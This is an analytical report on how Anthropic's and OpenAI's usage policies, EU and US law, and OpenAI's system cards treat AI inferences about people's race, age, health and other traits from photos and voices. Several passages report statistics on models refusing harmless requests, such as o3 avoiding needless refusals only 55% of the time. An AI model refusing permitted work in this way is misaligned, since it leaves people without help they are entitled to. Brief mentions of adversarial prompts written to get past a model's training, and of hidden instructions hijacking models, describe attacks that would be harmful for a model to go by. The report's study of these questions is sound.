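The review requirement does little to protect strangers in photos. If a user asks what insulin pumps are for, Claude can answer with general information about diabetes. If the user asks whether a woman photographed in a market has diabetes, the answer applies that information to her. But she receives no medical advice and nobody is making a decision about her care, so the dangers a reviewer could prevent do not arise. The risk to her is the disclosure of a private fact, so even a correct diagnosis could harm her.

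Anthropic deals with disclosure in a separate privacy clause, which forbids customers to misuse, collect or solicit private information, such as health data, without permission. That would clearly cover stealing the woman's medical records, but it is less clear whether it covers a conclusion drawn from a device she wears in public.

The rule is also awkward for people who ask about themselves. Anthropic applies its high-risk requirements to anyone who uses its products to make such a recommendation. Under a strict reading, a doctor would have to review Claude's diagnosis of a rash before the person who asked about their own rash could read it. Anthropic probably has providers of advice in mind. Its *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced the previous version, said the requirements applied to outputs for consumers, not to dealings between businesses. But it is still unclear what to do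 when the customer and the consumer are the same person.

OpenAI has made it clearer who its rule on professional advice applies to. *OpenAI updates usage policies*, a guide for companies by the law firm Baker Donelson, quotes the October 2025 policy as prohibiting the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", for example in medicine or law, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The present version instead forbids "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of this kind without such a professional. This wording covers a company selling a diagnosis app but not a person asking ChatGPT about their own rash.

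OpenAI separately requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in medicine. Like Anthropic's requirement, this rule concerns how an answer affects a patient. In OpenAI's policy, only the general language on privacy and sensitive attributes might stop a user from asking about a stranger's illness.

### How the clauses changed

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, lists five versions of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in September 2023, on two dates in June 2024, in September 2025 and in November 2026. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned facial recognition used to track people and forbade businesses to score individuals for trustworthiness or social behaviour. It did not mention biometric categorisation or criticism of people's bodies.

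The biometric clause first appeared in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June, and it listed the same characteristics as the current clause. That version also introduced a rule against using the model "to critique anyone's body shape or size", listed as an example of promoting unhealthy or unattainable standards. The current rule adds shaming and ranking, and links all three to harmful ideals of weight, shape or type.

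Anthropic has kept the list but added exceptions to the section around it. In June 2024, the policy had no general exemption for analysis that people had agreed to. It banned outright both scoring people for trustworthiness or social behaviour and building systems to recognise emotions. By November 2026, the ban on scoring applied only when customers acted without notification or consent, and emotion recognition was allowed for medical or safety reasons.

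Anthropic loosened its rules on hiring earlier. In 2023, it prohibited businesses from making automated decisions about whether individuals were employable. The June 2024 version of its policy, which prohibited inferring race from biometric data, allowed tools that screen CVs if a qualified person reviewed the results. The 2026 version still allows this, and specifies that it covers screening, ranking, advancing and rejecting candidates.

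Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest revisions as clarifications of existing rules. Clarifications can still matter to companies that build products on Claude. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for product teams, points out that customers and in-house lawyers can now hold a team to anything the policy states expressly. Its example is a feature that analyses individual employees' messages, which needs a sound basis in consent or law.

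Anthropic's new policy also lets it restrict access if it only suspects a violation. The September 2025 version, Rijo reports, allowed this if the company learned of one. The change matters for the biometric clause because one conversation rarely shows whether a photo belongs to a larger sorting system, though a customer who sends thousands of similar photos might give Anthropic reason to suspect one. Under the policy, a block does not in itself mean that the user has broken a rule, so a user whose question about someone's race triggers a safeguard may have done nothing wrong.

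OpenAI's clause dates back to at least 29 October 2025, when the company published a version of its policy with the same wording. It could have come from a January 2025 update that, according to OpenAI's changelog, clarified "prohibitions under applicable laws", but the entry does not list the changes.

Before that, OpenAI had separate rules for different products, having split its policy into three lists in January 2024 (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). One rule barred developers from asking their users for sensitive identifiers, whereas the present clause also covers inferring information without asking. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the lists with one policy for all its products, so the same clause now applies to ChatGPT users and to companies that build on OpenAI's models.

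OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarises the latest changes, which concern training other models, protecting young people, high-stakes uses and national security. The clause on classification did not change.

### A stranger's age

Anthropic's policy allows a user to upload a photo of a stranger on a train and ask how old he looks. Age is not on the policy's biometric list, and a single question does not amount to a categorisation system. The policy prohibits the question only if the user has another prohibited purpose, such as harassing the man or tracking him without his consent.

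It is unclear whether OpenAI's policy prohibits estimating a man's age from a photo. Saying that he looks about forty categorizes him by his face. OpenAI has also called age a sensitive trait in images, so "inferring sensitive attributes" could well include it. But OpenAI trained GPT-4o to hedge about sensitive traits, not to refuse, and it would be strange to train a model to answer questions that users are forbidden to ask.

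OpenAI's clause seems meant for people who sort or profile others, not for people who are idly curious, but users have to infer this from the examples. A cautious company lawyer could reasonably advise staff never to ask the question, even though many ordinary users wouldn't think it broke a rule.

Suppose a bar uses a camera and a model to estimate the age of everyone at the door. This is much closer to what OpenAI's clause describes, because the bar systematically classifies people by their faces and acts on the results. The clause has no exception for keeping minors out of bars, so the owner might need OpenAI to approve one. Anthropic's biometric clause still would not apply, since the trait is age. The bar could not track customers without their consent, but checking each person once and keeping no record does not look like tracking.

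Anthropic's more permissive text isn't obviously better for this use. Ren and colleagues found that models often mistake minors for adults, and neither policy sets an accuracy standard the owner could use to judge whether a model is good enough.

### Job applicants sorted by race

A company that asks a model to label job applicants' race from their photos would break OpenAI's policy by classifying individuals and inferring a sensitive attribute, and Anthropic's by using biometric data to infer a listed trait. If the company then favoured applicants of one race, it would also break Anthropic's ban on discriminatory practices. Having a qualified person review the results would not make the labelling acceptable under Anthropic's policy, because its requirements for high-risk uses apply in addition to its universal prohibitions.

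Anthropic's wording also covers quite well a company that asks Claude only for plain descriptions and then assigns the races itself. It forbids using Claude "as part of" a biometric categorisation system, so the ban can apply even if Claude doesn't assign the races.

If the company used applicants' names instead of their photos, Anthropic's biometric clause would not apply, but the ban on discrimination still would if the company rejected people based on the results. OpenAI's clause fits this case better because its example of inferring sensitive attributes does not mention faces or voices. Whether it applies is still arguable, because the main part of the clause refers to social behaviour, personal traits and biometric data, and a name is not clearly any of these.

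An employer that wants to find out whether its hiring is fair might ask applicants for permission to label their race from photos, and keep the labels away from the people who choose whom to hire. Anthropic's exemption for analysis that people have agreed to seems to allow this. The exemption covers only the section on surveillance, so the applicants' consent would not excuse discrimination. People who need a job may not feel free to refuse, however, and Anthropic sets no test for whether their agreement is genuine.

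OpenAI's policy is probably stricter on the same employer than it should be. The clause has no exception for consent or for fairness checks. Read literally, it would even stop the employer from using ChatGPT to sort applicants by the race they had entered on a form, because this is still classification by a personal trait. Following the clause that literally would make it harder for the employer to discover discrimination in its own hiring.

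Finally, suppose the company sorts applicants by apparent age. OpenAI's clause covers this about as well as it covers race. Anthropic's biometric clause does not cover it, although a qualified person would still have to review any screening of candidates. Anthropic's ban on discrimination probably does cover it. The ban applies to "protected attributes" and gives race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste and disability as examples. Age is not among them, but the employment law of many countries protects it. Anthropic's June 2024 wording left less doubt, because its list of attributes ended with "any other identifying trait".

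## How much of the line comes from law?

European law explains most of Anthropic's ban on inferring traits from biometric data and some of OpenAI's ban on classifying people. It does not explain why OpenAI's wording could also cover gender, age and body size, since the main European lists leave those traits out. The best-known US biometric law restricts collecting face scans and has little to do with what people infer from a face, though some newer state rules do cover inferences.

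### The EU's ban on biometric categorisation

The European Union's AI Act, dated June 2024, bans a short list of AI practices outright. Article 5(1)(g) covers systems that categorise individual people by inferring their race, sexual orientation, sex life, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership from their biometric data. Gender, age, health and body size are not on the list. The ban applies to companies that sell such systems and organisations that use them. It took effect on 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

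The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this ban unchanged, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new prohibitions concern intimate images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Authorities have been able to enforce the older bans since August 2025. A year after those bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them.

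There are no cases to go by, so the best guide is the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines favour a narrow reading of the bans because the fines are so high. The ban covers systems that claim to tell people's race from their voices, or their religion from their faces or tattoos. The word "claim" suggests that a system need not work to be illegal. Sorting people by skin colour or eye colour is allowed, and sorting them by clothes or accessories does not count as biometric categorisation. A system that guessed the market woman's sexual orientation from her rainbow badge would therefore escape the ban, regardless of its accuracy. Written text is not biometric data, although the rhythm of somebody's typing can be.

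The distinction between skin colour and race could be easy to exploit. An employer might have an assistant sort applicants by skin tone and then treat the groups as races. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear how the ban applies to systems designed to avoid naming a sensitive trait while producing a similar result.

The ban also applies only when a system categorises people individually. According to the European Commission, a system does this if it estimates each person's ethnicity to compile statistics, but not if it assigns a whole group to a category without looking at its members. The newspaper that wanted to count people of each race in a bank's advertisements would be categorising individuals, even though it planned to publish only percentages.

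### Exceptions and private users

The Act exempts categorisation that is an unavoidable part of another commercial service, such as a filter that measures a shopper's face to show how glasses would look. It also exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. This lets developers check, for example, that the photos used to train a hiring system represent different ethnic groups fairly. The newspaper might qualify for this exemption if its collection of advertisements counted as such a dataset.

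The July 2026 amendments made it easier to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, extended permission to use sensitive data for this purpose from providers of high-risk systems to providers and users of AI generally. Under its strict conditions, other data must be inadequate for the task, no other party may have access to the sensitive data, and the organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. An employer that sent applicants' photos to an assistant hosted by another company might find it hard to meet the condition on access.

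The Act's obligations on organisations do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a private user does not break the Act by asking an assistant what race the woman in the market is. The assistant's maker still has duties. The European Commission expects makers to exclude prohibited uses in their terms and to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse where feasible and proportionate. It accepts that when a ban depends on the customer's purpose, the maker may have to rely mainly on its terms and instructions, and on acting when it learns of misuse.

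This largely explains why vendors put the legal list in documents for customers. OpenAI addresses its help page on the Act to individual users as well as developers and businesses, but does not mention the exclusion for personal use. The page's only example of the exception for lawfully acquired datasets is law enforcement, which could mislead a developer who wants to balance a collection of photos.

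### Categorisation that is legal but regulated

Categorisation that the Act doesn't ban can still be "high-risk". This class includes systems intended to categorise people biometrically by inferring "sensitive or protected attributes". A system that inferred illnesses from faces would be included, because the European Commission ties the class to the sensitive data listed in EU data protection law, which includes health. Age and gender are less clear, because EU law protects people from discrimination on both grounds but neither is on the data protection list. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported in July 2026 that the Commission had issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

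Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. The systems must also be suitably accurate, which the vendors' usage policies don't require. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this class of system. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards.

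Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A general assistant is not high-risk just because it could answer a question about someone's health from a photo. Makers therefore have a legal reason to state in their policies that their assistants are not for categorising people. A customer who turns an assistant into a system for categorising people can take on the maker's duties.

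The Act also classes some uses of AI as high-risk regardless of the trait involved, including recruitment and the pricing of life and health insurance. It would cover an insurer that used AI to estimate applicants' weight from photos and set their premiums, even though body size is on none of the lists.

Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use a biometric categorisation system have had to inform the people exposed to it, except in some law enforcement uses. The law firm Cobalt notes that the amendments did not postpone the Act's transparency obligations. A bar that estimated customers' ages from their faces at the door would probably have to tell them.

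### Guesses as sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers more kinds of evidence than faces and voices. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It also prohibits processing genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Exceptions include the person's explicit consent. A badge, a name or a letter can be enough for Article 9 to apply.

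In 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that data can be sensitive even when it reveals a trait only indirectly. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and provided for some of the details to appear online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, so the court held that publishing such details amounted to processing sensitive data.

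Two later rulings are relevant to guesses that may be wrong. In a 2023 case concerning Meta (C-252/21), the court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In a 2024 case (C-21/23), it treated customers' orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though they might have been buying for someone else.

A company can't avoid Article 9 of the GDPR by showing that its guess was unreliable. If an assistant concludes that an identifiable woman is probably gay, the statement is likely to be sensitive data about her even if she is straight. Hedging makes the answer more honest but doesn't necessarily change its legal status. OpenAI separates ungrounded inferences from sensitive trait attributions by how much the evidence can support, a distinction with no clear equivalent in Article 9. A wrong guess can create a further problem, because the GDPR requires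 personal data to be accurate and lets people demand corrections.

It is less certain how weak a clue to a trait can be and still count as sensitive data. A partner's name and an order for medicine are fairly strong clues. If every picture from which somebody might guess ethnicity counted, almost every photo of a person would, and the GDPR's explanatory text advises against routinely treating photos that way. An assistant's written answer is more clearly sensitive data than the photo, because the assistant has drawn the conclusion.

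The GDPR exempts private individuals who process data for purely personal purposes, but not the companies that provide the means to do so. If the woman in the market is identifiable, the assistant's vendor may be processing her health data when the assistant tells a user that she has diabetes, and the vendor has no practical way to ask for her consent. The GDPR therefore gives vendors a better legal reason for caution about strangers' health than the AI Act's ban does.

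Explicit consent can make processing sensitive data lawful under the GDPR, but the AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation has no exception for consent. In the European Commission's view, the ban narrows what data protection law would otherwise allow. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this unsettled, because the Act also states that it does not affect the GDPR.

### Templates and inferences in American law

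The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 9 that applies across all industries. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, which makes this law riskier for companies to break than most.

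Illinois's biometric privacy law regulates collecting sets of measurements from a face or voice, not inferring traits. Its definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as height and weight. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that numerical "face signatures" fell outside the law because they could not identify anyone. A model that estimates a stranger's age without producing anything that could identify them may also fall outside it. The law gives vendors a much stronger reason to avoid face recognition than to avoid answering questions about race.

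Colorado's privacy rules, in force since 2023, regulate the inference itself. They define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions drawn from personal data that indicate someone's racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health condition, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship status. Companies covered by the rules generally need consent to make these inferences, whatever the evidence. But the underlying law does not treat job applicants as consumers, so applicants whom an employer sorted by apparent race would have to rely on laws against discrimination instead.

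Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) covers health information that a company extrapolates from other data, including by machine learning. It is aimed at companies that, for example, infer from someone's shopping that she is pregnant. Companies need consent to collect such information unless they need it to provide something the consumer has requested, so this exception may apply to a user who asks about their own rash but not to a stranger in a photo.

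### Which restrictions the law explains

The table shows which traits each list covers. Illinois's law has no column because it does not list traits.

| Trait | AI Act's ban on biometric inference | GDPR's sensitive data | Colorado's sensitive inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gender | No | No | No |
| Age | No | No | No |
| Body size | No | Only if it reveals something about health | Only if it indicates a health condition |
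| Health | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's biometric clause lists exactly the same traits as the AI Act. The clause took effect on 6 June 2024, a week before the date on the final Act, but the Act's text was already settled by then. If Anthropic had followed the GDPR's list instead, the clause would have included health. Anthropic applies the clause worldwide, which the Act does not require. But Anthropic's policy makes an exemption for consent, so an app that guessed users' race from their selfies could comply with the policy and still be illegal in the EU.

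OpenAI's clause resembles a different part of the Act, the ban on social scoring, which covers the "evaluation or classification" of people based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. OpenAI uses almost the same words. But the Act prohibits this only when it happens over a period of time and the resulting score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or occurs in an unrelated setting. OpenAI left those conditions out, which may be why a rule aimed at social scoring, read literally, also covers a user who asks how old a passer-by looks.

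These laws do not explain Anthropic's rule against ranking people's bodies or OpenAI's rule against shaming minors for their bodies. OpenAI's restriction on medical advice more clearly comes from law, since it applies to advice that requires a licence.

The law also explains little about why a model would refuse a private user's single question. In 2023, before the AI Act was final, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4V to refuse many questions about people in photos. The GDPR and the Illinois law were in force by then and may have encouraged caution, but neither lists gender or age as a trait that companies may not infer. Some newer laws even require companies to find out which of their users are minors.

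## How have companies' instructions to their models changed since 2020?

Between 2020 and 2022, Google and Microsoft removed some personal traits from the outputs of their face-analysis services. GPT-4V writes free text, so OpenAI could not remove traits from its outputs in the same way. Instead, in 2023 it trained the model to refuse most questions about traits such as age and race. OpenAI later let its models give hedged answers about some traits inferred from voices, and relaxed its refusals when users asked for pictures of people. Its main system cards have not included scores for ungrounded inference since April 2025, but this does not show that OpenAI dropped the rule.

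### Face-analysis services before assistants

Before assistants could read photos, developers who wanted to analyse faces usually rented software from a cloud company. They sent in a picture and got back a fixed set of labels, such as "man" or "smiling". A company that no longer wanted to infer a trait could simply stop returning the label for it.

In February 2020, Google told developers that Cloud Vision, its image-labelling service, would tag people as "person" instead of "man" or "woman". Google said that appearance does not reveal a person's gender and that it wanted to avoid unfair bias. The service still made other inferences from faces, estimating whether they showed joy, sorrow, anger or surprise.

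In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the parts of its Face service that estimated age, gender and emotion. It closed them to new customers immediately and gave existing customers a year to adapt. Microsoft said that scientists did not agree on what emotions are, and that customers could use such labels to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. It also withdrew labels for hair, facial hair and make-up, which mostly describe what is visible. It kept the technology for use in an app for blind people.

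Amazon's Rekognition continued to return an estimated age range and a male or female label after both rivals had withdrawn theirs. Amazon tells customers in its documentation that the gender label reflects physical appearance, not gender identity, and advises them not to use it for decisions that affect someone's rights, privacy or access to services. Amazon thus kept the label but tried to limit its use, much as a usage policy does.

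A vision-language model learns to estimate a stranger's age the same way it learns to date a car or describe a painting, from a vast number of pictures and texts. It has no list of labels that a company could delete to prevent one kind of answer. The company has to train the model to decline certain questions, and the model may end up declining too many or too few.

### GPT-4V: refusing most questions about people

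Early versions of GPT-4V readily drew conclusions about people. Before the launch in September 2023, OpenAI asked outside experts, known as red teamers, to look for harmful behaviour. When they asked the model to choose between several options and explain its choice, its explanations often contained stereotypes. In another test, they gave it a computer-generated picture of a woman and asked it to advise her, and it talked about body weight and body positivity although they had not mentioned her weight. A rule that covered only direct questions about traits would not have applied here.

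OpenAI used the red teamers' prompts to train GPT-4V. Each training example paired a request with the desired answer, and human reviewers checked the examples. For a photo of someone and a question about their personality type, for instance, the desired answer was a one-line apology. After this training, the model refused 100% of the requests for ungrounded inferences in OpenAI's internal tests.

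That figure covers only requests that the model was supposed to refuse. OpenAI gave no figure for how often the model refused harmless questions about people. The company called the refusals "a conservative approach" and hoped that later models could answer questions about people where the risk was low.

The model's refusals were also often too long. The share that met OpenAI's standard for brevity rose from 7.5% to only 50% during training. OpenAI does not say what the long refusals contained, but a model that explains at length why it cannot judge someone's personality may end up commenting on the person anyway.

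OpenAI treated age and race separately, as sensitive traits. It tested how well GPT-4V recognised gender, race and age in public collections of face photos by having it choose from five answers. The model did about equally well on all three. OpenAI pointed out that a tool that performs equally well for every group can still cause harm, depending on how people use it. It trained the model to refuse most requests about sensitive traits.

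Over a thousand people tried GPT-4V during a three-month trial, and OpenAI examined samples of their requests from July and August 2023. About a fifth of the sampled prompts asked for a general explanation or description of a picture. OpenAI looked closely at several risks, including the risk that the model would infer people's health from their photos. It concluded that GPT-4V was not fit for any medical function, partly because the model sometimes gave both right and wrong answers to the same question about a medical image. But OpenAI's published list of refusals does not mention a stranger's health.

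OpenAI wanted to discuss "fundamental questions" with the public, including whether models should be allowed to infer gender, race or emotions from pictures. It also asked whether blind users should receive special consideration, an issue that had come up in the Be My Eyes pilot.

### GPT-4o: hedging about accents

In August 2024, OpenAI treated voices less uniformly than it had treated photos. It had GPT-4o refuse to make inferences about speakers that the audio couldn't support, but give hedged answers about sensitive traits such as accents.

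The table compares what OpenAI published about the six traits for the two models. The lists it draws on give only examples, so "not named" does not mean the model was allowed to answer.

| Trait | GPT-4V, images (2023) | GPT-4o, voices (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Refuse, as a sensitive trait | Refuse, as an ungrounded inference |
| Gender | Refuse in most cases, as a sensitive trait | Refuse to infer gender identity |
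| Age | Refuse, as a sensitive trait | Not named |
| Body size | Not named | Not named |
| Health | Not named | Not named |
| Sexual orientation | Not named | Refuse, as an ungrounded inference |

OpenAI wanted both models to refuse questions about race, but for different reasons, so relaxing one of the rules could make their responses differ. If OpenAI allowed hedged answers about sensitive traits in photos, as it does for recordings, its models would answer questions about race based on a person's face but still refuse those based on a voice.

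Age is the most noticeable omission from the list for voices. People can often tell a child's voice from an old man's, so age seems to belong with accents among the traits to hedge. The list of ungrounded inferences includes appearance, such as eye colour and attractiveness, so a question about a speaker's weight would probably fall there.

OpenAI gave GPT-4o a single score for both kinds of request. An early version behaved correctly 60% of the time and the released version 84%. The remaining 16% could include answers to questions about intelligence, refusals to discuss an accent, or accents stated as fact. Insulting or misjudging a speaker by answering a question about intelligence is a more serious mistake than annoying a user by refusing to discuss an accent.

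OpenAI did separate the two kinds of mistake when it tested whether GPT-4o would identify speakers. The released model correctly refused 98% of the requests it should refuse, but answered only 83% of those it should answer, such as naming the source of a famous quotation. Most of its failures were therefore probably unnecessary refusals, unless the test contained far more requests that it should refuse. The errors about traits may have followed the same pattern, but the combined score doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake.

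OpenAI's hedging rule for GPT-4o applied to recordings. For pictures, OpenAI referred to its earlier work on GPT-4V and reported no additional risks, but did not say that GPT-4o should now hedge about age or race.

### Fewer refusals in image generation

OpenAI began to argue more openly against unnecessary refusals in early 2025. It revised the Model Spec in February, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented the new version as a defence of intellectual freedom. The company wrote that models should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully but still refuse to give detailed instructions for violating personal privacy.

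In March 2025, OpenAI let GPT-4o generate images in ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained the policy for this feature in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wrote that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to narrower rules aimed at preventing real-world harm.

In two of Jang's examples, the model had previously refused requests to make a person's eyes "look more Asian" and to make a person heavier. OpenAI had not given it clear guidelines on such requests, and the refusals unintentionally implied that these attributes were offensive in themselves. Jang and her colleagues asked themselves whether their discomfort with a request came from personal taste or from a real prospect of harm.

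Jang also argued that companies tend to misjudge what people lose when a model refuses. Staff can easily imagine a worst case, so they end up requiring small everyday benefits to outweigh it, while nobody counts the pictures that people never make because of a refusal. She did not think that employees of an AI company should decide what other people may create. She expected some readers to think the new policy lowered safety standards but disagreed, partly because OpenAI now had more precise technical means of blocking harmful pictures.

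Under the policy, people who did not want the model to depict them could still join an opt-out list, and OpenAI chose stricter protections for minors.

Jang wrote about making pictures and did not extend the argument to interpreting them. A user who asks for a heavier version of someone has chosen the trait, and the picture doesn't indicate what the person really weighs. But an assistant that describes a woman in a photo as overweight is making a claim about her actual weight, which may be wrong or unwelcome.

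Her point about stigma is easier to transfer. If an assistant describes a man's coat, dog and haircut but will not mention that he is fat or dark-skinned, it treats those features as shameful. That is a good reason to let models describe visible features plainly, but a much weaker reason to let them guess at diabetes or sexual orientation, where the main objections are that the guess may be false and the fact may be private.

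A more permissive policy also did not always make a product more permissive. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) tested how several models handled difficult image requests, including acceptable ones that a cautious model might reject. GPT-4o avoided needless refusals 86% of the time, compared with 55% for the newer o3, which could pass requests to the same image generator, and 64% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI did not say how many of these requests concerned anyone's traits.

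### The last published scores

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, about three weeks after the new image policy, it was still training its models to refuse ungrounded inferences from photos. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. While reasoning, they can crop and enlarge a picture to examine small details such as a badge or a medical device. OpenAI had also trained them to reason about its safety rules before replying, so the reasoning that helps them find clues can also lead them to leave some of those clues out of their answers.

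OpenAI tested the models on ordinary requests and on adversarial ones, which are written to get around a model's training. A score of 1 means the model behaved correctly every time.

| Test | o3 | o4-mini | o1 (older model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded inference, ordinary requests | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial requests | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Identifying people, ordinary requests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
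| Identifying people, adversarial requests | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

All three models refused to identify people at least as reliably as they refused to make ungrounded inferences, except that o1 did slightly worse at refusing to identify people when the requests were adversarial. This may be because naming someone is easier to define than drawing an unsupported conclusion. Although o3 and the smaller o4-mini had the same written rule, o4-mini failed on about one adversarial request in five and o3 on about one in twelve.

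GPT-4V refused 100% of such requests, but OpenAI does not say that it used the same test for the newer figures, and it did not divide the earlier result into ordinary and adversarial requests. The figures therefore do not show that OpenAI's models have become worse since GPT-4V.

OpenAI listed identity, sensitive traits and ungrounded inferences as three kinds of question about people that GPT-4V should refuse. In describing these refusals for o3 and o4-mini, it lists only identity and ungrounded inferences. OpenAI may have decided that its models could answer questions about someone's apparent age or race. It may equally have left out sensitive traits for brevity, since it says only that its safeguards "include" the other two. Outside tests of the assistants are a better guide to which explanation is true.

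The same card includes a related text-only test called BBQ, a standard test of social bias that asks questions about people described in short passages. Some passages do not contain the answer, and the model should then reply that it cannot tell. If it picks someone anyway, it is making the kind of inference that OpenAI calls ungrounded when a model makes it from a photo. On the questions that the passage does not answer, o3 was right 94% of the time, o1 96% and o4-mini 82%.

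### What later system cards test

In July 2025, OpenAI introduced a set of image tests with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the tests combined pictures and text in six categories: hate, extremism, illicit behaviour, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. None of these categories concerned inferences about a person's traits. OpenAI has used versions of this set for its main models since then.

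| System card | Date | Test of ungrounded inference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | September 2023 | Images: 100% refused |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Voices: 84% correct, combined with sensitive traits |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Images: 81–99% correct |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | None among the image tests |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None among the main image tests |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | None among the image tests |
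| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | None among the image tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None among the main image tests |

The missing scores may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI often retires a test once its models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this reason for dropping two tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model. On ordinary requests, o3 scored 0.99 and had little room to improve. There was more room on adversarial requests, where o3 scored 0.92 and o4-mini only 0.81.

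OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company removed illicit behaviour and attack planning from its image tests because it measured those harms elsewhere. The section on images does not mention ungrounded inference, though OpenAI could be testing it elsewhere or without publishing the results.

Another of OpenAI's methods is unlikely to fill the gap. Before releasing GPT-5.6, the company took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and counted how many replies broke its content rules. This shows how the model behaves with ordinary users, not just testers. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company excluded conversations involving more than text, so the sample would not have included a conversation in which a user uploaded a photo and asked about the person's race.

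OpenAI continued to test its models for bias, but the tests changed. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) still includes results for BBQ. The bias section for GPT-5.6 has only one test, which compares the model's replies to users with typically male and typically female names. The test checks the replies for harmful stereotypes, so it can detect when a model acts on an unstated guess about the user's gender. It does not measure what the model infers about a stranger in a picture.

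With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI introduced a rule that the agent should not do online research to "fetch or infer" personal data that people strongly expect to remain private. The rule would presumably apply if a user gave the agent a neighbour's name and asked it to work out from her posts whether she is ill, even though no photo is involved. In OpenAI's test, the agent correctly refused privacy-invasive tasks 98.5% of the time.

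Under the other rule, the agent should refuse to make high-stakes decisions about matters such as housing, jobs or credit based on highly sensitive personal data. The agent passed all ten of OpenAI's manual tests, but ten is a small sample. A model that failed one time in four would still have about a 6% chance of passing them all.

### From refusals to safe completions

With GPT-5, OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle risky requests in general. It had previously taught them to decide whether a request was allowed, then either help fully or refuse, but found that this worked badly when a user's purpose was unclear. It now judges the model's answer instead of the request, a method it calls safe completion. The model should be as helpful as it can within the safety rules, which may mean giving a general answer without the dangerous details.

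OpenAI's examples come from biology and computer security. It did not connect the method with personal traits, but the method might apply to them. If a user asks whether the woman in the market photo has diabetes, a model trained only to refuse would decline. A model trained to complete the request safely might say that the device on her arm looks like an insulin pump and explain what such pumps do without concluding that she has diabetes, though most users would still work out the answer.

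By September 2026, OpenAI was also treating unnecessary caution as a fault, reporting that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats". OpenAI did not say how it applied this standard to questions about people. The standard would probably allow a short hedge, such as "she looks about forty, but photos can mislead", but not a paragraph on the ethics of guessing ages.

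OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply stricter limits around eating disorders and risks to body image when OpenAI knows or believes the user is under 18. The card does not specify whether those limits rule out a plain estimate of someone's weight.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec says about traits

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) applies to the company's models generally. In the October 2025 edition, the closest rule to one about traits was headed "Protect people's privacy". It told models not to respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information was available somewhere online. Neither developers nor users could override this rule.

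The privacy rule does not mention traits in images. Its examples involve looking up information, such as a mayor's personal phone number or the home addresses of a company's employees. The rule might cover a question about the woman with the pump, since diabetes is plainly sensitive information. But a user who asks how old a passer-by looks wants an impression of a picture rather than a recorded fact, and the rule does not settle whether that is private.

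Under the same rule, OpenAI also counted excessive refusals as mistakes, such as refusing to give the mayor's office number, or refusing to list local estate agents to protect private individuals. Whether something is private depends partly on the context. By that reasoning, a model should not refuse every question about a person's appearance just because some answers could be intrusive.

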